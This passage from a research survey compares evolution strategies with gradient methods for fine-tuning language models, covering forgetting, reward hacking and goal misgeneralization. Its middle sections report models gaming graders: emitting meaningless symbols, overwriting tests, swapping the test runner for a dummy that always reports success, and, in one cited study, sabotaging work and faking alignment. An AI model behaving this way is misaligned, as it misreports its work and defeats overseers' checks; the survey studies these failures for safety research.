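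They also measured KL divergence, the change in the models' output probabilities, on all four tasks after each stage of training. They divided the average change on the other three tasks by the change on the task used for training at that stage. Over three runs, this ratio averaged 0.53 for the ES (standard deviation 0.41) and 0.23 for GRPO (standard deviation 0.11), so the size of the difference is very uncertain. KL divergence had been low in an earlier experiment that used an ES to train for concise answers, but that advantage did not carry over to this sequence of tasks.

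Training on later tasks also made the ES model worse at earlier ones. Its Countdown accuracy averaged 74.5% right after Countdown training and 64.9% after the other three tasks, while the GRPO model's rose from 69.2% to 70.5%. But ES had some useful side effects, such as raising chemistry accuracy from 63.8% to 69.5% before the model had any chemistry training.

Abdi and colleagues had already called the losses catastrophic forgetting, the usual name for a network losing old abilities as it learns new ones. They trained a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model on Countdown, with ES and with GRPO, and tracked its score on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short passage. The ES model neared its best Countdown score after about 200 steps, but its HellaSwag score kept falling after that, to about 10% below its peak. The GRPO model's HellaSwag score stayed stable. Abdi and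 colleagues attributed the forgetting to the size and density of the ES changes, but they tested only one old ability.

The damage depends on the direction in which the weights move as well as the distance. When Hoy and colleagues moved a model's weights along each method's direction, MMLU and IFEval scores fell faster per unit of distance in the GRPO direction than in the ES direction, which did about as much damage as a random one. ES seems to do more harm overall because it moves the weights much farther.

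### Reducing the forgetting

*Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies* (Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with more tasks and models. The paper, like the original ES method, comes from Cognizant AI Lab. In one ES run, HellaSwag accuracy fell by 8 points in the first 300 steps and then recovered by the end, so the researchers describe the losses as drift that can reverse. GRPO also caused forgetting in some cases, notably when training on logic problems sharply lowered a model's score on school mathematics. Across all settings, the median change on other tasks was −2.5 points for ES and +0.3 for GRPO.

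If the random walk causes the forgetting, then scoring more copies should reduce it, because the squared distance is proportional to 1/N. A cheaper remedy is to pull the weights back toward their original values after every step. The researchers call this Anchored Weight Decay. In its simplest form, the pull is

θ_new = θ − αλ(θ − θ₀)

where θ₀ is the original model and λ sets the strength. They used λ = 10. At the original method's learning rate of 0.0005, each step then undoes 0.5% of the accumulated movement. By the random-walk formula, a weight with no effect on the reward would level off at about the distance it would otherwise cover in 100 steps. A weight that matters can still move, because the reward keeps pushing it the same way.

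The table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points, after training on Countdown. Each figure is the average of three runs.

| Method | Countdown | Average of six other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ES, 30 copies | +45.3 | −5.2 |
| ES, 128 copies | +48.6 | −0.6 |
| ES, 256 copies | +48.4 | +0.3 |
| ES, 30 copies, with the pull | +43.8 | −1.0 |

The pull removed most of the average loss, but it lowered the Countdown score by 1.5 points and increased running time by 1% to 2%. The exact size of the loss without the pull is uncertain because it varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points. But both ways of limiting the random walk reduced the forgetting, which is good evidence that the walk was a major cause.

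Even with these remedies, the ES models' weights moved more than ten times as far as the GRPO model's. But their output probabilities on the other tasks changed about as much as GRPO's. On Countdown itself, GRPO changed the probabilities much more than any version of ES did, though they reached about the same accuracy.

Ba and colleagues also found that a model can move far without forgetting much. They trained three models on school mathematics and tested them on five other tasks. With one answer per question, training with the ES changed the average score on those tasks by between −0.5 and +1.5 points. GRPO did slightly better with one answer, but the ES did better when each model had 32 attempts. Ba and colleagues suspect that the forgetting Abdi and colleagues saw came from overfitting to a training set of only 200 examples. The random walk seems a better explanation, because Schweighofer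 and colleagues also used 200 examples and nearly eliminated the forgetting by scoring more copies. A small training set could still make forgetting worse by leaving more directions unconstrained.

### Genetic drift and goals

In an ES, weights that don't affect the reward wander by chance, and they wander farther when there are fewer copies. Biologists call a similar process neutral genetic drift. A gene variant that doesn't affect survival can become common or disappear by chance, and chance has more influence in a small population. Hoy and colleagues cite work that found a similar random walk in the evolution of the H3N2 influenza virus. In their idealized account of gradient descent, by contrast, a weight that doesn't affect the reward stays where it started.

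Drift could matter to the argument from goals, because an ES keeps changing a model's weights even after the model earns full reward. In the maze with red doors, if models that pursue doors and models that pursue red objects lie in the same flat region, an ES could in principle move a model from one goal to the other without changing its score.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that a random change to a model's weights is very unlikely to have much effect on behavior that depends on only a few directions. If a model's goals depend on only a few directions, an ES could take a long random walk while barely changing them. The paper also finds that real fine-tuning doesn't follow this pattern and damages safe behavior more than random changes would. Gradient-based training might therefore be more likely than an ES to disturb a model's goals, even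 though it moves the weights much less.

The existing comparisons can't show whether the two methods give models different goals, because none of them tested the trained models in situations that would reveal such a difference. They do show that two models with equal scores on one task can differ in what else they know and how well they follow instructions, but a model can lose knowledge without acquiring a new goal. Liang and colleagues suggest that equally successful random changes may differ in their effects on safety, and Cognizant's *LLM Fine-Tuning Doesn't Have to Mean Forgetting* (2026) names safety as the laboratory's next subject.

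## Does evolutionary training exploit a faulty reward less often?

Qiu and colleagues compared an evolution strategy (ES) with GRPO, the standard gradient method, on reward hacking. A model hacks its reward when it scores well on the reward as written but fails at what the reward was meant to measure. In their experiment, models trained with GRPO sometimes did this, while those trained with the ES never did. The experiment was small, and the leading explanation for the result has little to do with evolution itself.

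### Rewarding short answers

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B to answer questions briefly. For each question they wrote down the shortest correct answer, and the reward was

R = −|length of the model's answer − length of the shortest correct answer|

with length counted in characters. Nothing in this reward depends on whether the answer is right. There were only two training questions. One was "Solve: 3 + 5 =", so any single character earned the maximum reward. The other was a logic question whose answer was "No", so any two characters did. The researchers then tested the models on eight other questions, such as the capital of France.

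They ran each setting four times for 1,000 steps, and both methods generated 30 answers per question in each step. Some GRPO runs had a penalty on KL divergence from the original model, with weight β. When β was 0 or 0.01, GRPO sometimes produced models that answered with a few meaningless symbols. ES had no such penalty, and none of its models did this. A forum summary of the method mentions a couple of ES hacks, but neither the revised paper nor an earlier version reports any.

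The researchers rescaled the reward so that 1 means a perfect length and 0 means a length that is off by 2,000 characters. The fourth column of the table converts the reward back into characters.

| Method | Did any run hack? | Reward | Average error in length | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | Yes | 0.867 | 266 | 0.861 |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | Yes | 0.871 | 258 | 1.354 |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | No | 0.911 | 178 | 1.591 |
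| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | No | 0.881 | 238 | 1.384 |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | No | 0.889 | 222 | 0.274 |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | No | 0.919 | 162 | 0.813 |

These averages leave out the models that hacked, so the first two rows describe only the GRPO runs that didn't. That probably helps explain why KL divergence looks lowest for GRPO without a KL penalty. Even among the remaining models, GRPO's results varied much more from run to run than ES's.

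With a small penalty (β = 0.0167), GRPO didn't hack and reached almost the same reward as the better ES setting, so the advantage of the ES was that it didn't require finding the right penalty. The table also covers only eight ES runs. An ES that hacked in 31% of runs would still have a 5% chance of not hacking in any of eight.

Cognizant has advertised "no observable reward hacking" as a strength of the method. Qiu and colleagues also listed a lower tendency to hack among the advantages of ES in a 2026 conference presentation of the work. The direct evidence that ES hacks less is the experiment with two training questions.

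### Two explanations

Qiu and colleagues' main explanation is that hacks are narrow peaks in the reward. With enough noise, an ES can move toward a broad peak instead of a higher but narrower one. So if a model that outputs meaningless symbols has mostly low-scoring neighbors, an ES is unlikely to move toward it.

They also suggest that GRPO is more likely to find a hack because it picks tokens at random. Suppose the original model gives a meaningless answer once in 1,000 tries. GRPO generates 30,000 answers to each question over 1,000 steps, so it would produce about 30 such answers even if training never made them more common. Each time, it would make those exact symbols more probable. The ES always scores a copy on its most probable answers, so it can't reward the symbols until a random change to the weights makes them a copy's most probable answer.

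Suppose that happens to one copy out of 30, and the other 29 all earn the same lower reward. Standardizing the rewards gives the hacking copy a score of √29, or about 5.4, however large its reward was. With Qiu and colleagues' settings, the resulting update moves the model only about 9% of the way toward that copy. If the hack is narrow, a model 9% of the way there probably doesn't hack, and few of the next 30 copies will either. But if the hack is broad, several copies will hack in the same step, and their contributions to the update will add up.

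The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, because the ES differed from GRPO both in smoothing the reward over nearby weights and in always choosing the most probable token. Scoring the ES copies on randomly sampled answers would remove the second difference.

### Are hacks narrow?

When the method first appeared, a commenter on an AI safety forum accepted that an ES with larger noise favors broader peaks but doubted that this would reduce hacking in general. Whether a behavior counts as a hack depends on what people intended, which the reward function doesn't record. There is no obvious reason why small changes to the weights would disrupt the behaviors people dislike more than others.

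This objection is strong. Hacks far outnumber correct answers in the conciseness experiment, since every character except 8 is a hack when the model is asked for 3 + 5. The ES-trained model may have kept giving real answers because it already knew them before training and needed only a small change to shorten them. A model that didn't know the answers might have moved to meaningless symbols just as easily.

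Researchers could test this hypothesis by adding random noise to the weights of models that hack and models that don't, then comparing how quickly their rewards fall. If hacks are narrow, the hacking models should lose reward faster.

### Flat regions without evolution

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues made a similar measurement while using a gradient method to train a model with a billion weights to summarize forum posts (*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). The reward came from a second model that imitated the judgments of a third, more reliable one. At several points in training, the researchers tried 32 random changes to the weights and recorded the largest drop in reward. When the weights moved to a region where such changes lowered the reward less, the reward also predicted the third model's judgments more accurately.

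They explain this by considering two nearly identical answers that receive very different scores. If the true quality of an answer changes gradually, at least one of the scores must be wrong. On a sharp peak, a model tends to produce many such pairs, so high scores there are less trustworthy. The proof assumes that answers vary continuously, as a robot's movements do, but text doesn't. It also isn't obvious how to measure the distance between two pieces of text.

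To make training prefer flatter regions, they subtracted a penalty from the reward. With J for the model's average reward and γ for the strength of the penalty, training maximizes

J(θ) − γ ‖∇J(θ)‖²

The second term is the squared steepness of the reward at the current weights. The program works out how this term changes by comparing the gradient at the current weights with the gradient a short distance uphill. Unlike the smoothing in an ES, this penalty disappears at the exact top of any peak, however narrow. But the penalty is large on the steep sides of a narrow peak, so both methods make a model less likely to climb the peak and settle there.

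In their clearest test of hacking, a language model saw the correct answer to each school mathematics problem and scored responses from 1 to 5. Without a safeguard, the model being trained learned to fool this grader with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The table shows the percentage of test problems that models of two sizes actually solved.

| | 0.5 billion weights | 1.5 billion weights |
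|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No safeguard | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Steepness penalty | 41.0 | 67.8 |

Without a safeguard, training nearly destroyed the larger model's ability to solve the problems. The steepness penalty worked better than the KL penalty on both models, even though it didn't require the models to stay close to their original behavior. In a run with the smaller model, the reward became steeper just as the hacking began.

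*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports similar results for image generators, which hacked the reward less when their gradients were calculated from a flattened version of it. Both studies used gradient methods, so a preference for flat regions can reduce hacking without random search, selection or a population of models. If an ES does hack less, smoothing is a plausible reason, and researchers can get a similar benefit by modifying gradient descent. But neither study included an ES, so they don't establish that smoothing caused the difference in the conciseness experiment, which could still be due to the way the ES chose its tokens.

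Ackermann and colleagues warn that a reward could also have broad peaks in the wrong places. A preference for flat regions might then make reward hacking more likely. They didn't see this in their experiments.

### A hack that smoothing only delayed

In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a case where flatness offered little protection. They trained a model with 3 billion weights on mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole that let it earn the reward without solving the problem, then measured its true performance on problems without the loophole. They tried ordinary reinforcement learning, the steepness penalty, and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which adjusts the weights according to the worst result among nearby weights. An ES uses the average instead.

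The table shows the true reward at its highest point and after one and two passes through the training data. The last row is the researchers' own method.

| Method | Highest | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Steepness penalty | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Updates limited to trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |

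Preferring flat regions delayed the hack but didn't prevent it. After two passes, all three of the other methods had produced models that relied entirely on the loophole. A likely reason is that the hack also lies in a fairly flat region, where small changes to the weights may not disrupt it much. A shortcut that works on many problems may be simpler than the mathematics it replaces.

Deng and colleagues' own method first trains the model briefly on clean examples of the intended behavior and records the main directions in which its weights move. During reinforcement learning, it allows changes only in those directions. This worked much better, but it requires clean examples, which developers may not have for the tasks where they most fear reward hacking.

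These results suggest that an ES would avoid fragile hacks but learn robust ones. How much protection that offers depends on which kind is more common in practice, which nobody has measured.

### Hacking in digital evolution

Evolutionary methods have a long record of exploiting faulty rewards. Joel Lehman and many other researchers collected examples in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, first published in 2018. In one, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to move quickly, and some grew tall and rigid and briefly reached a high speed by falling over. Another system evolved repairs for faulty programs and compared each program's output with a file of correct answers, and one of the repairs it evolved deleted that file.

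Current evolutionary systems still exploit faulty rewards. AlphaEvolve, a Google system, searches for better programs by having a language model write variations on the most successful ones. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how mathematicians use AlphaEvolve, reports that reward hacks are a frequent failure. One user described a program that created a new type of list and "updated the meaning of length" for it. The developers added an AI critic to look for loopholes before each search began, but hacks remained common.

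An optimizer can exploit a faulty reward without using gradients or representing the flaw. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that keeping the highest-scoring outputs is enough. Suppose 1% of a model's answers fool the grader and get the top score. A program that generates 100 answers and keeps the best has a 63% chance of finding at least one. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) reports reward hacking even when the optimizer changes only the instructions given to a model, not its weights.

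So using evolution doesn't by itself prevent reward hacking. But most of these systems keep successful individuals intact, so one creature or program that finds a narrow exploit can pass it on. A modern ES discards its copies of the model and averages their changes, which might make it less prone to reward hacking than other evolutionary methods.

Averaging doesn't always stop an ES from exploiting a faulty reward either. Patryk Chrabaszcz, Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter reported in 2018 that a simple averaging ES had found a bug in the Atari game Qbert. The trained network used the bug to collect an enormous number of points instead of playing the game normally, though the networks were much smaller than language models.

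### Coding tasks with faulty graders

Reward hacking now matters most in coding, where programs usually grade a model's work by running tests. These graders often have flaws. The team that trained *Avalon-M1* (2026), a system of cooperating AI agents, made 305 fixes across 114 collections of training tasks during a single run. In one public collection, the model could find the correct solution in the project's version history.

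In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov deliberately trained two language models on coding tasks with exploitable graders. They used gradient-based reinforcement learning without a KL penalty and didn't tell the models about the flaws. Both models learned to hack the graders by overwriting tests, copying expected answers and defining objects that counted as equal to anything. The researchers designed some tasks so that no single trick would work on all of them, but one model got around this by replacing the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success.

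No comparable experiment with an ES appears to have been published. It would be a much better test than the conciseness experiment, because the hacks are varied and some take several steps. The choice of model would matter a lot. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. The researchers found it harder than expected to train models to hack with reinforcement learning. They suspect this is because Qwen 3 models don't readily carry a tendency to hack from one problem to another, while GPT-OSS models do so much more easily. Most ES experiments have used Qwen models, so a low rate of hacking in one of them might be due more to the model than to the optimizer.

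A model that learns to hack its reward may also start to misbehave in other ways. In a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, models that learned to hack in real coding environments also sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to be aligned. When Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with public models, the models consistently learned to hack but only sometimes misbehaved in other ways.

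Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no wider misbehavior. Their models hacked more often on new coding tasks and cheated at chess, but scored close to zero on the tests for sabotage and similar conduct that MacDiarmid and colleagues used. The results didn't change after further training in which the models were told never to hack and learned to ignore the instruction. One possible reason for the difference is that the earlier studies first trained their models on documents describing the hacks, which may have taught the models to associate hacking with a malicious character. Yudelson and Ivanov also say their training may have been too weak.

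Nobody seems to have checked whether hacks learned under an ES spread this way. Since gradient-based studies disagree, an ES result would be hard to interpret without comparing it to a model trained with gradients in the same environment. The result would also be hard to predict, because an ES changes a model's weights much more than GRPO does, and most of that change is random.

### Why reward hacking is not goal misgeneralization

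Researchers often group reward hacking and goal misgeneralization together. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), for example, lists goal misgeneralization among the synonyms and closely related terms for reward hacking. Both can leave a model pursuing something its developers didn't intend, but they have different causes.

In reward hacking, the reward is wrong, and the model finds behavior that scores well but that the developers would have scored badly if they had understood it. In goal misgeneralization, the reward may be right in every training case, but it doesn't distinguish the intended goal from the one the model learns.

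One way to tell goal misgeneralization from reward hacking is to apply the training reward to the bad behavior. If a program trained in the red-door mazes later walks past a blue door to reach a red box, the training reward gives it 0, so the behavior is goal misgeneralization. Now suppose a training maze has a faulty sensor that also registers a door whenever the program bumps into a certain wall. A program that keeps bumping into that wall earns 1 every time, so it is reward hacking.

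The remedies differ too. Developers can stop the wall-bumping by repairing the sensor, but even a perfect sensor won't fix the red box problem. To fix that, they need to include mazes with blue doors in training or find another way to influence which goal the program learns.

A hack also raises the reward during training, so the optimizer can favor it. But in the red-door mazes, pursuing red objects earns no more reward than pursuing doors. An ES could therefore avoid every hack and still produce a program that pursues red objects.

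Contraception, the main example in the argument from goals, is a case of goal misgeneralization rather than reward hacking, because it lowers genetic fitness, the quantity that natural selection optimizes. Artificial sweeteners can be described either way, depending on which reward one considers. A diet drink hacks the brain's reward for sweetness, because it triggers the reward without supplying the calories, but the taste for it is a misgeneralized goal with respect to fitness.

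## Does the choice of optimizer change the goal a network learns?

Researchers have often used gradient methods to train networks on tasks where two goals earn the same reward, then tested which goal the networks learned. A limited search of published research found no such test with an evolution strategy (ES) or a genetic algorithm. This is the main missing experiment in the dispute over the arguments from evolution. The indirect evidence is mixed, and most of it comes from test cases that resemble the training cases, where different goals can produce the same behavior.

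### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reported the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. The best known uses CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels. The agent (the network that plays) starts on the left, must get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so an agent that just went right earned as much as one that went for the coin. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still got past the obstacles skillfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

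Langosco and colleagues measured competence and preference separately, because a low test score could also come from agents that died before reaching the coin. They counted an agent that died or got stuck as a failure of capability, and one that reached the end without the coin as a case of goal misgeneralization. They also calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it. The trained agents missed it somewhat less often, so the coin had some influence on them.

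Putting the coin in a random position in just 2% of the training levels made the agents go for it much more reliably.

The paper also gives a formal definition, which compares two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. Either the agent is pursuing some goal R, or it is a "device" d, a fixed set of reactions to what is in front of it. The probability of the path under each explanation is

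p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

where η is the probability given to each goal or set of reactions in advance. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward but the first number is, on average, larger than the second. On artificial paths across a grid, the definition gave a 99.99% probability of goal pursuit to a path that led straight to the goal's old location. It gave only 7% to a path that wandered at random until it met a memorized route. The calculation is impractical in complicated environments, so experimenters usually just count where agents go.

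Another of their games resembles the example of sugar and fitness. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest took one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys, though it needed only half of them, before opening the last chests.

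All these agents learned by PPO, a gradient method that also trains the network to predict how much reward is still to come. In CoinRun, that prediction was highest beside the end wall, where the coin had always been. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went through it and kept going right in all 114 trials. So a single training run produced two different stand-ins for the coin, the end wall in the network's predictions and moving right in its behavior. A basic ES has no reward prediction, so if ES agents behaved differently from PPO agents, the missing prediction might be the cause.

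### One training procedure, several goals

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which suggested that it had learned to pursue a color instead of a shape.

Other researchers later trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of this maze. They retrained one agent 100 times, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training levels. Given a red line and a yellow gem, most agents went for the gem. When the line was green, many went for the line instead. Some agents with opposite preferences were equally good at reaching what they preferred.

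The cause was that computers store each pixel's color as red, green and blue values, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent could find the yellow line using only the red values or only the green values, and chance affected which it learned to use. The backgrounds also mattered, because their textures were unevenly spread among the three colors. With black backgrounds, it no longer made a difference whether the line was red or green. In a further experiment, 512 agents were trained to reach a white line, and exactly one preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining fully competent.

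Comparing optimizers therefore requires measuring how often each goal appears over many runs. If one ES agent pursued the gem and one PPO agent pursued the line, that would not show that the optimizer caused the difference, because two PPO agents can differ in the same way. Larger networks also vary between seeds. When researchers trained 25 copies of the language model BERT with different seeds, a test for gender stereotypes about occupations gave correlations ranging from about 0.2 to 0.7.

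In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) measured preferences in more detail. They trained 298 agents to reach either one object, such as a red cross, or two in succession. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects, with 100 trials for each of the 276 possible pairs. They counted how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither, so that failing to reach either object wasn't counted as a preference.

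The preferences were surprisingly orderly, considering that training had not required the agents to rank anything. Suppose every object has a score s, and an agent chooses object A over object B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Scores that Brown and Young fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 90% of the remaining pairs.

Shape usually mattered more than color, the opposite of the result with the yellow gem. Brown and Young attribute this to their convolutional network, a common design for processing images. But Langosco and colleagues also used a convolutional network and PPO, so the difference must come from something more specific, such as the objects, the backgrounds or the details of the network.

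Brown and Young also built a model of how training on one object changes an agent's interest in others. If φ_g lists the features of the training object and φ lists those of another object, the score of the other object is proportional to

φ · S Sᵀ φ_g / ‖Sᵀ φ_g‖²

where S is a table, fitted to the agents' behavior, that describes how strongly each feature affects learning. As a made-up example, suppose S gives shape a weight of 2 and color a weight of 1, with no interaction between them. These weights enter the formula squared, as 4 and 1. After training on a red cross, a blue cross would then have 4/5 of the red cross's score and a red ring would have 1/5.

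Brown and Young interpret S as a measure of which objects the network design treats as similar. But they fitted S only to PPO agents, so it could partly reflect PPO. Researchers could directly test whether the optimizer changes which features a network learns to pursue by training ES agents in the same mazes and fitting S again.

The training objective can also affect the goal a network learns. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares maximizing the average reward over all levels, the usual objective, with minimizing the worst-case regret, where regret is how far an agent falls short of the best possible result. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training approximately maximizes the average reward, but not when it approximately minimizes the worst-case regret. In grid-world experiments, regret-based methods were more robust, though they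 didn't always find the solution that the theory describes. Minimizing regret can help only if pursuing the wrong goal earns less reward than pursuing the intended one on some available level, because otherwise an agent with the wrong goal has no extra regret.

An evolution strategy (ES) maximizes a smoothed objective, which could lead a network to learn a different goal than it would under gradient descent, even with the same reward and levels.

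### The nearest evolutionary comparison

*When Does Neuroevolution Outcompete Reinforcement Learning in Transfer Learning Tasks?* (Nisioti, Pedersen et al., 2025) compared several evolutionary methods with PPO on tasks of increasing difficulty. Networks had to imitate digital circuits in some tasks and steer simulated robots through mazes or over obstacles in others. The evolutionary methods often beat PPO at building on skills from earlier levels.

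The evolutionary methods differed a great deal from one another. NEAT, which evolves a network's structure along with its weights, did well on many of the tasks. HyperNEAT, which evolves a small network that then sets the weights of a larger one, was worse at carrying skills over but better at escaping dead ends. Many of the evolutionary methods' advantages over PPO disappeared when the robots had more complicated bodies.

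These experiments measured whether the networks could do harder tasks, not which of two goals they pursued. They suggest that a result for one evolutionary method may not apply to another. If NEAT agents went for the coin and PPO agents didn't, the cause could be that NEAT changes the network's structure, rather than that it searches randomly.

### Training by guessing

Researchers have also tested whether networks need a particular optimizer to learn sensible solutions. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tried what may be the crudest method possible, which they call guess and check. A program sets every weight to a random number between −1 and 1. If the network classifies all the training images correctly, the program keeps it. Otherwise, the program guesses again.

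Guessing weights is practical only with very little data, so Chiang and colleagues used between 2 and 32 training images from two classes. Their network had more than 10,000 weights, enough that some settings would get every training image right and all 10,000 test images wrong. Yet the networks found by guessing did about as well on the test images as gradient-trained networks with a similar training error. Chiang and colleagues concluded that good solutions take up much more of the space of possible weights than bad ones, so almost any method that fits the training data will probably find a good one. They call this the volume hypothesis.

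They also tried two other gradient-free methods on somewhat larger sets of images. One changes a single weight at a time, and the other makes small random changes to the best network found so far, much like Rechenberg's original evolution strategy. Both generalized about as well as gradient descent.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, had already compared how often random sampling and gradient descent find each solution. They trained a network up to a million times to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, and recorded how each trained network labeled 100 test images. They treated each set of 100 labels as one solution, giving about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible solutions. They also estimated how often each solution would appear if one drew weights at random and kept only networks that fit the training data.

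If P(f) is the share of random weight settings that produce solution f, and P(S) is the share that fits the training data, then each solution that fits should appear with probability

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

In the maze with red doors, for example, suppose that 3% of random weight settings produce a network that goes to doors, 1% produce one that goes to red objects, and the rest fail. Both kinds of successful network earn full reward. Random sampling would then produce a door-seeking network in 75% of successful runs (0.03/0.04). An optimizer that behaved like random sampling would do the same, and its results would still vary from seed to seed.

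In the digit experiment, 97.7% of the gradient-trained networks arrived at one of only 913 solutions, all of which also turned up in random sampling. Mingard and colleagues concluded that a network generalizes well mainly because of its design, and that the optimizer makes a smaller difference.

The agreement is impressive, but all the optimizers listed are variants of gradient descent. The estimate for random sampling also relies on an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

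### Objections to the volume hypothesis

In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) found a flaw in the guess-and-check experiment. Its starting weights, between −1 and 1, are unusually large for gradient descent and make the network's outputs very large. Once the network classifies every training image correctly, these large outputs make the measured error tiny, so the gradient nearly vanishes. Training then effectively stops, even if some images are only barely on the right side of the boundary between the classes.

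Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks with gradient descent and 2,000 by guessing, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With large starting weights, gradient descent averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images and guessing averaged 82.8%. With standard starting weights, gradient descent rose to 96.3%, while guessing stayed about the same. Gradient descent therefore finds better solutions than most of those that fit the data, which the volume hypothesis can't explain.

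Peleg and Hein also varied the networks' width and depth. Wider networks did better with gradient descent, but width made little difference with guess and check, so they attribute the benefit to the optimizer. Deeper networks did worse with both methods, which they attribute to the network's design. But in a simplified mathematical model of a network, guess and check provably generalizes worse as width increases and better as depth increases.

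The latest theoretical work makes a stronger case for the network's design. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, study a learner that picks at random among all the weight settings that fit the training data. Nobody could run such a learner in practice, but it has no preference for simple solutions, so anything it learns must come from the network and the data. They prove that if a small network can explain the data, the large network's chance of error on a new example is at most about

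w d W D / n

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here w and d are the width and depth of the small network, W and D are those of the large one, and n is the number of training examples. The reason is that a large network can carry out a small network's computation in an enormous number of ways, so solutions that match a small network take up far more space than solutions that memorize.

Simple solutions can thus dominate without help from the optimizer, though Peleg and Hein's results show that a good optimizer can do better than guessing. It is unclear whether an ES would too, but its steps follow a smoothed gradient on average, so it may share much of gradient descent's advantage.

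These results don't show which goal a network learns, because they all concern new examples from the same source as the training data. In the maze experiment, those examples would be more mazes with red doors, where door-seeking and red-seeking networks both behave correctly. Both networks are successes under the theorem of Madhow and Wang, and they would be the same solution under the method of Mingard and colleagues. Researchers could adapt that method by defining a solution as a network's behavior in 100 mazes with blue doors, then compare how often random sampling, gradient descent and an ES arrive at each goal.

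### The same picture from different networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) provides the most striking evidence on the other side. It uses networks from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its color, so running it on every position draws a complete picture. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents of the next generation, and the evolutionary algorithm NEAT then mutated and recombined their networks. Visitors eventually bred pictures of recognizable objects, including a skull.

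Kumar and colleagues then trained a second network to draw the same skull by gradient descent. It had the same structure as the evolved network but started with random weights. The two pictures looked identical. To see how each network worked, the researchers drew the output of every internal unit as a separate picture.

In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared early and lasted through the later layers, and separate units handled features such as the eyes and the mouth. The gradient-trained network had no such order, and symmetry appeared only in its final layer. Changing one weight in the evolved network could widen the mouth or make the skull wink, but changing one in the gradient-trained network only distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the evolved network's organization unified and factored, and the gradient-trained network's fractured and entangled. A later paper,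 *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), describes the same contrast for a picture of a butterfly.

The optimizer was far from the only thing that differed between the two skulls:

| | Evolved network | Gradient-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Target | None, as visitors followed whatever interested them | One finished picture |
| Structure | Grew from a smaller network | Fixed at its final size |
| Starting weights | Inherited from networks for earlier pictures | Random |
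| Feedback | A person's choice among 15 pictures | The error at every pixel |

Any of these could explain the result. Kumar and colleagues expect that evolutionary algorithms would often produce fractured networks too if they aimed at a single fixed target. ES fine-tuning fits that description because it uses a fixed reward and a fixed network structure. A direct test would give an ES the same structure, random starting weights and skull picture that gradient descent received. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find well-organized solutions to this kind of problem, but only in networks with a narrow range of depths and connection patterns. This suggests that the network's structure was at least part of the cause.

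The skulls also show that networks can work differently inside but behave identically. The picture contains the network's output for every possible input, so no test of behavior could tell the two networks apart. An ES and gradient descent could likewise produce networks that work differently but pursue the same goal in every situation. The internal difference may affect behavior only after further training. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compares evolved and gradient-trained picture networks during further training with gradient descent, and finds that the well-organized ones are less prone to forgetting.

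### Rival predictions

The competing explanations predict different results if researchers train many CoinRun agents with an ES and many with a gradient method until both reach the same training reward:

| What decides the goal | Expected result with the coin in a random place | What should change the result |
|---|---|---|
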